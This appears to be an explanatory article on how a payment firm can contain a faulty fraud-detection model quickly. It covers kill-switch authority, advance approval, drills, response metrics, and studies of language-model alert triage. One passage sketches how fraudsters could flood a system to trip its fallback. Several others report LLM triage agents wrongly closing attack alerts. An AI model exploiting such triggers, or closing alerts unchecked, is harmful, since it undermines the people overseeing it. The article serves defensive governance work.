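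This is a good reason to spend a few minutes looking at declined payments first. Each minute costs €1,800. If the fault is the cause, only about 3% of declined payments would be fraudulent, compared with about 63% in an attack. A fraud analyst who recognises regular customers should be able to tell which it is from a sample of twenty declined payments.

### Friday evening with a switch ready

The timeline is much shorter if the hypothetical firm has already approved switching to fixed rules once an analyst rules out an attack.

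| Time (invented example) | What happens | Wrong declines so far |
|---|---|---|
| 17:40 | The data field changes | 0 |
| 17:55 | The system alert fires | 5,400 |
| 17:56 | The on-call engineer acknowledges it and calls a fraud analyst | 5,760 |
| 17:59 | The analyst has read twenty declined payments, most of them from regular customers | 6,840 |
| 18:00 | The engineer switches to fixed rules | 7,200 |

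With a time-to-action of five minutes, the wrong declines cost €36,000, compared with about €7.1 million over the slow weekend. Nobody yet knows that a data field caused the declines.

Detection time now accounts for three-quarters of the harm. The six-second detector would reduce the wrong declines here from 7,200 to about 1,840, though it would have made almost no difference on the slow weekend. A firm therefore gains much more from better detection once it can act on an alert quickly.

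The fallback gives people time to find the cause, but it keeps costing money until the model returns. The fixed rules would have cost €300,000 if engineers had repaired the data field at 14:00 on Saturday and switched the model back on, and €975,000 if the firm had waited until 11:00 on Monday.

### False triggers, deliberate triggers and fallbacks that fail

A switch that reacts to every alert would be expensive. If each of the seven daily false alarms from the segment tests moved all payments to fixed rules for an hour, the firm would lose €105,000 a day. Moving only the segment that raised the alarm, at 60 payments a minute, would reduce the loss to about €525 a day, assuming that the cost of the fallback is proportional to traffic.

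An automatic switch can also turn the model back on too soon. Once fixed rules take over, the decline rate returns to normal because the faulty model no longer decides anything. If the program restores the model in response, the wrong declines will start again. The model can keep scoring payments without affecting them, so that engineers can see whether its scores are still wrong. A tighten-only rule is also most useful here, because it lets the program switch the model off but requires a person to switch it back on.

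Fraudsters could try to trigger the switch to simpler rules. To imitate the hypothetical fault, they would have to send about 360 obviously suspicious payments a minute for fifteen minutes, or 5,400 in all. Software can send that many small payments with stolen card numbers. Once the firm had switched, the fraudsters would send the payments they wanted to get through.

The analyst's sample is one defence, because the declined payments would come from stolen cards rather than from regular customers at their usual shops. The firm can also lower its value limits whenever it switches to fixed rules, so that an attacker gains less from the change. Keeping the exact trigger secret also helps, although a patient attacker may work it out by trial and error.

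The fallback can fail too. Fixed rules written three years ago may block a popular new shop or rely on a data feed that no longer exists. They may also use the same input field as the model, so a fault in that field would affect both. An earlier model version may no longer run on the current servers. A firm that first discovers such a problem during an incident has to fix the fallback as well as the original system.

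The best way to test the fixed rules is to use them regularly. If the invented firm sent a random 1% of payments through them for two hours every week, the test would cost about €300 a week. Engineers would see immediately whether the rules worked and how many more customers they refused. Weeks later, fraud reports would show what the rules had missed, and the firm could replace the assumed €15,000 an hour with a figure based on its own payments.

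## How can people decide faster and still decide well?

A tested fallback saves time only if somebody on duty has the authority to switch to it. In the slow version of the invented example, finding the model owner and waiting for the committee caused 91% of the wrong declines. A firm can shorten both waits by settling in advance who decides, on what evidence and by when.

| Practice | Delay it shortens in the slow example | Main cost |
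|---|---|---|
| Named authority with deputies | Finding the owner, 15 hours | Two people on call at all times |
| Committee approval of triggers in advance | Obtaining authority, 45 hours | Committee time and an occasional wrong switch |
| Time limits with automatic escalation | Triage, 50 minutes, and the wrong rating that came out of it | More telephone calls at night |
| Evidence attached to the ticket | Gathering evidence, 4 hours | Building and updating the software |
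| Contacts and duties agreed with suppliers | Repairing the data field after containment | Fees for weekend support |
| Timed drills | Carrying out the change, 30 minutes | A few minutes on the fallback |

### Who may stop the model?

Duffus and May (2026), in *Who Is Authorized to Shut Off the Bank’s AI?*, argue that a kill switch needs a named person who can take the model offline, clear conditions for using it, and somebody who answers to the regulator afterwards. They say few banks have settled all three for their riskiest systems. Both work for the compliance company Wolters Kluwer. They don't measure how much time having a named person saves.

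Having deputies makes it more likely that the firm can reach someone quickly. If one person answers the phone within five minutes 80% of the time, a firm that relies on her alone will fail to reach anyone that quickly in one incident out of five. If it can also call two equally reliable deputies, all three will miss the call less than 1% of the time, provided they miss calls independently. They would not if, for example, all three were at the same staff party on a Friday evening. If six people share the main duty and the deputy's duty, each will be on call one week in three.

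A firm can give the person on duty the power to stop a model while the model owner remains answerable for its design. *Governing AI execution as institutional infrastructure*, a sponsored article about a June 2026 roundtable, reports that participants objected to naming a single owner because this often puts the blame on people who can't control the outcome. That is a fair objection to making one person answer for everything, which dividing the responsibilities avoids.

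### Approving the stop before the incident

A pre-authorised action is a containment step that the committee has approved in advance, so a named person or a program may take it without asking again. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), a paper on who controls advanced AI, compares such advance rules to the limits at which stock exchanges halt trading. Exchanges set these limits in calm conditions so that nobody has to choose them in a panic. The paper offers the comparison as an argument and doesn't test whether advance rules lead to better decisions.

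The committee also has to decide how much evidence is enough. Members of the Artificial Intelligence Consortium, a forum of UK regulators, firms and academics, proposed four steps for handling a failing AI system: identify the type of failure, detect it from observable signals, gather the minimum evidence needed to diagnose it, and contain it with controls chosen beforehand (Bank of England, *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes*, 2026).

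For the invented firm, the minimum evidence could be a fraud analyst's review of twenty declined payments. The committee might allow the switch to fixed rules if she judges no more than six of them fraudulent. On the earlier figures, about 3% of declined payments would be fraudulent in a fault and 63% in an attack. If the analyst judged every payment correctly, this test would almost always allow the switch in a fault and would wrongly allow it in about 0.25% of attacks. If she misjudged one payment in five, the test would wrongly allow the switch in about 1% of attacks, and 13% of faults would go to the incident commander for a slower decision. Committee members can debate these error rates at a normal meeting, when they have more time to think than they would during an incident.

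An approval that covers an AI agent should lapse when the agent's tools or prompts change. The FSB warns that new tools or prompts can change an agent's capabilities, according to PYMNTS.

After each use of an advance approval, the committee should review whether the person followed the conditions and whether the conditions were sensible. Rosenbacke and colleagues want such reviews to judge a decision by what people knew and recorded when they made it, even if it turned out badly. They also point to Toyota's factories, where any worker may pull a cord to stop the line without being punished. An engineer who expects blame for a false stop will wait for more evidence, and the firm will lose the time that advance approval was meant to save.

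### Decision rights for the invented firm

| Decision (invented example) | Who may order it | Condition | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move a small segment to fixed rules | Monitoring program | The segment's alarm fires, and it has under 1% of payments | At once; an engineer checks within an hour |
| Move all payments to fixed rules | On-call engineer, after a fraud analyst's check | At most 6 of 20 sampled declines look fraudulent | 10 minutes after the alert, then the incident commander decides |
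| Move all payments when the sample is unclear | Incident commander or deputy | Waiting looks more harmful than switching | 30 minutes after the severity rating, then the executive on call decides |
| Lower the maximum payment value | Head of fraud operations or deputy | The model may be approving fraud | 30 minutes after the severity rating, then the executive on call decides |
| Leave the model on in a level 1 incident | Executive on call | A written reason on the ticket | Lapses after 30 minutes unless renewed |
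| Change the decline threshold | Model owner or deputy | Validators have already tested the new value | Lapses after 24 hours |
| Return the model after a data repair | Model owner and validator together | Replay and a 5% trial give normal results | None; the committee receives a report |
| Return a retrained model, or keep the fallback for over 14 days | Model risk committee | The validator has given an opinion | A special meeting if the next one is too late |
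| Report to the regulator | Compliance officer on duty | The incident meets the legal test | The legal deadline |

The slow firm had deadlines too, but they didn't help because the engineer rated the incident as medium. Software can prevent this mistake by setting a provisional severity from the number of excess declines and letting people lower it only with a written reason. The invented fault would then have been rated level 1 at 17:55, and a containment decision would have been due by 18:25.

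When a time limit passes, the software should call the next person in the table. It shouldn't switch the model off just because nobody answered, since nobody would have ruled out an attack. For a level 1 incident, it makes sense to call the engineer, analyst and commander at the same time, because calling them in turn for five minutes each would allow another 5,400 wrong declines. These limits are based on this kind of arithmetic, and a controlled trial would be much stronger evidence.

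### Evidence, suppliers and drills

A responder works faster if the ticket already contains the decline graph, recent software releases, changed inputs and a sample of declined payments. *Diviner* (Ghosh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Meta in which language models collect this kind of evidence after an alert and suggest causes. The system is not allowed to fix anything, so engineers decide what to do.

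In teams whose experts had written diagnostic procedures for the system, incidents handled with it took about 52% less time from detection to mitigation. In teams without such procedures, the reduction was between zero and 10%. Because the incidents were not assigned at random, part of the difference may come from the kinds of incidents or teams. Still, the gap suggests that the written procedures matter at least as much as the model. A firm has to pay experts to write them and keep them current.

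The system found the exact cause in 45% of the cases Meta scored and pointed in a useful direction in 60%. It took a median of 15 minutes to reach a conclusion. If the invented firm waited that long before containing the fault, it would wrongly decline another 5,400 payments and often still not know the cause. The evidence should therefore arrive while people are deciding on containment, but they shouldn't wait for it.

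Much of this doesn't need a language model. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey, makes this point about RCACopilot, a tool for diagnosing cloud incidents. RCACopilot's program for collecting diagnostic data has been in production longer than its model for predicting causes, so the program's record doesn't show that the model is reliable.

If an outside supplier provides the faulty data field, the firm may not be able to repair it alone. Duffus and May recommend contracts that require the supplier to report incidents promptly, let the bank see the model and its data, and warn the bank when the model changes. They add that the person a bank names as owner of a supplier's model has no real authority over it unless the contract gives the bank the right to stop it.

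The invented firm can switch to fixed rules without its supplier's help, so the benefit of supplier support is a faster recovery. Fixed rules are assumed to cost the firm €15,000 an hour, so a repair at 22:00 on Friday instead of 9:00 on Monday would save €885,000. The firm can weigh that saving, and how often it expects such faults, against the supplier's fee for weekend staff.

Drills show whether these arrangements work. Rosenbacke and colleagues call a stop authority that nobody has used or tested "a claim, not a fact". Participants at the June roundtable said firms must test what happens when an automated process fails midway. These are opinions, but the reasoning seems sound, because people discover out-of-date telephone numbers and missing permissions only when they try to follow the procedure.

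In a realistic drill, the firm pages people without warning on a weekend, times every stage and moves all payments to fixed rules for ten minutes. The weekly test with 1% of payments can't show whether the rules cope with 200 payments a second. Ten minutes on full traffic would cost about €2,500, plus staff time. Some drills should simulate an attack, in which the right decision is to leave the model on, so that people don't learn to switch to the rules without checking whether they should.

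Even twelve successful drills in a row don't rule out a failure rate as high as 22%, at 95% confidence, if the switch has the same chance of failing each time.

### Measuring the response

| Measure | Definition | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Median time-to-action | The time within which people acted in half of incidents | Hides the slowest cases |
| 95th percentile of time-to-action | The time within which people acted in 95% of incidents | May leave out the worst case when incidents are few |
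| Alerts that expire unread | Share of alerts that reach their deadline before anyone records a judgement | Looks good if staff close alerts in bulk |
| Harm per incident | Wrong declines × €5 plus extra missed frauds × €95 | Stays incomplete until fraud reports arrive |
| False stops | Stops of a model that was working properly | Looks good if people are afraid to stop anything |

A single very slow incident can make the average time-to-action badly misleading. Suppose the invented firm has 40 incidents in a year. People take ten minutes to act in 36 of them, an hour in three, and 65 hours and 35 minutes in the last, the slow weekend. The average is 112 minutes, although no incident took close to that time. If the firm then halved its usual response time to five minutes, the average would fall by only 4.5 minutes, and managers might conclude that the effort had been wasted.

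The median in this example is ten minutes and the 95th percentile is an hour, so neither would reveal the weekend delay. With 40 incidents, the two longest times don't affect the 95th percentile, however long they are. The firm should therefore report the longest time as well, and include incidents that are still open, using the time elapsed so far.

Teams need to count unread alerts separately for each severity level, because one unread alert about the overall decline rate can matter more than fifty about small segments. An alert should also count as read only if someone has recorded a judgement about it. Otherwise, the Citigroup trader who dismissed 711 warnings with one click would count as having read them all.

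The best number of false stops is probably above zero. Under the earlier assumptions, a false alarm that puts the firm on fixed rules for an hour costs €25,000, including €10,000 for the disruption of switching. The slow weekend cost as much as 284 of these false alarms. A firm that never stops a model that is working properly may be demanding too much certainty. Rosenbacke and colleagues warn against treating the number of stops as a score, and think the number of decisions that changed after somebody challenged them is more informative.

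UK firms will also need records of incidents they contained in time. The FCA has confirmed that its rules on reporting major incidents will extend to significant AI failures and near misses, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026).

### Can language models do the triage?

Recent tests of language models in triage mostly use cybersecurity alerts, so they are only indirect evidence about payments. Huynh and colleagues compared a system of fixed rules and stored reference notes with the same system plus a small language model. They ran ten simulated cases three times each. All 30 results passed the automatic validity checks without the model, but only 18 passed with it, even though the software corrected the model's output every time. Adding the model also made the analysis take 38 seconds longer on average.

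The test favoured the rules because the researchers had already written rules and notes for every type of alert in it. No security analysts judged whether the model's explanations were useful. The model's slowness would also be a problem in a surge of alerts. The test computer could run only one model request at a time and took 307 seconds to process eight alerts. At that pace, the 103 alerts that the invented fault might trigger would take 66 minutes.

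*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) gave a larger model, GPT-4.1, the harder task of searching security logs and then either closing an alert or sending it to an analyst. The test used 1,247 alerts from a recorded four-day attack scenario, 225 of them from the attack. Five common ways of organising the model's work were tested, and each missed at least 40.4% of the attack alerts. The method that would look best to a manager who considered only workload sent just 8.5% of all alerts to analysts, but it missed 54.2% of the attack alerts.

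Many of the mistakes followed searches that found nothing. One method closed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches returned no records, compared with 30.3% when at least one search returned something. An empty result may only mean that the model searched in the wrong place. To prevent a related mistake, the system Ghosh and colleagues describe at Meta doesn't count a timed-out search as evidence that a symptom is absent.

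Asking the model to review its own work made the results worse. Under one method, the review corrected 16 wrong decisions but made 79 right ones wrong.

Tsegai and colleagues then built a system that separates these roles. One agent proposes a decision, another challenges it without seeing the first agent's private reasoning, and a judge requires stronger evidence to close an alert. The system missed only 3.1% of attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, close to the 18% that came from the attack. But the researchers designed it after studying the other methods' errors on the same alerts, so it may do less well on new ones. Models newer than GPT-4.1, which dates from April 2025, may also make fewer mistakes under any of these methods.

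Extra checking takes time. *CORTEX* (2025) reports that a group of cooperating agents reduced the false-positive rate in security triage from 24.9% to 14.2%, but took a median of 152 seconds, compared with 45 for a single agent. In the invented incident, the extra 107 seconds would mean about 650 more wrong declines. That may be acceptable for a better judgement, but the analyst's sample of twenty payments takes only about half a minute longer than the group of agents did and addresses the actual question of whether the customers are honest.

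A payment firm could let a language model summarise evidence, group related alerts and raise an incident's severity. Letting the model close an alert about the overall decline rate would be risky, because nobody may look at it again. Checking a random sample of closed alerts is a weak safeguard. If one in 200 involves a real fault, a sample of 50 will include none of them 78% of the time. The firm would learn more by adding simulated faults to the queue and counting how many the model closes.

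### Does a person have to approve every action?

A "human in the loop" is a person who must approve an automated action before it takes effect. In *Agents of change*, a speech on 30 June, Breeden (2026), a deputy governor of the Bank of England, discussed AI agents that trade in markets or shop for customers. She said that relying on a human in the loop for every action by an agent "is unlikely to be realistic". She also said that more sophisticated governance may be needed, and raised the possibility of kill switches for whole markets. CNA's *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI* describes the speech as a potential shift, after years in which the Bank had insisted that existing frameworks were sufficient.

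Others put more weight on human approval. According to InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026), the FSB's final guidance is that financial firms should define, based on risk, when an AI agent must ask a person for permission. Rosenbacke and colleagues want a named person behind every consequential decision.

Most firms haven't yet had to choose between deciding faster and deciding well. Legal 500 reports that in a UK survey published in October 2026, 80% of the 105 firms that answered the full questionnaire had deployed AI agents, but mostly to support decisions that people made and carried out.

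The two positions are easier to judge against the time that each step allows.

| Step | Time available | What a person can do |
|---|---|---|
| Decide one instant payment | Less than ten seconds | Nothing useful |
| Release one held online order | Hours, until the shop ships it | Review it, if there aren't too many |
| Switch all payments to fixed rules | Minutes | Check a sample and give the order |
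| Return the model to service | Hours or days | Examine replay and trial results |
| Approve a model, its limits and its triggers | Weeks | Hear objections and demand changes |

Breeden's point holds for single payments. If each review took one minute, the invented firm would need 12,000 reviewers working at all times to check every payment, and 240 to check only the payments a healthy model declines. But people have enough time for the last three steps, which affect far more customers.

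Rosenbacke and colleagues wouldn't necessarily disagree, because they count an agent's standing instructions as decisions that need a named person. One person could approve an agent's limits, and the agent could then act thousands of times within them. It is harder to agree on which decisions are consequential. A refused payment of €50 seems minor to the firm, though it may not be to a customer whose rent is due, and 21,600 wrong refusals an hour are serious. Rules for human approval must therefore consider totals as well as single payments.

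A program could switch all payments to fixed rules by itself, with a person checking afterwards. In a fault, an immediate switch would save about €8,000 compared with the fast version of the invented example, where people take five minutes. In an attack, it would cost about €87,000, even if somebody reversed it after five minutes. As in the earlier calculation, switching without checking first pays only if fewer than about 8% of such alerts are attacks. A firm that doesn't know this share should keep the human check for the whole system and let the program act alone on small segments, where a mistake costs little.

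The five-minute check is useful only if the analyst examines the payments carefully. She reads twenty payments in three minutes, or nine seconds each, while the alert on her screen indicates a possible fault. If she just agrees with the alert, her review adds delay without protecting the firm. Gaube and colleagues warn that people who oversee AI can miss its errors and add their own. They also describe an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but have no real power to do so.

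The firm can use drills with known answers to test whether analysts' approval is a formality, as it would be if they approved the switch in eight out of ten simulated attacks. The approval rate on real requests can't show this, since a careful reviewer also approves most requests if most of them are sound. The firm can make independent judgement more likely by having the analyst record how many payments look fraudulent before she sees the system's recommendation. If nine seconds a payment proves too short, a second analyst could read half the sample, which would give each of them eighteen seconds a payment without delaying the switch.
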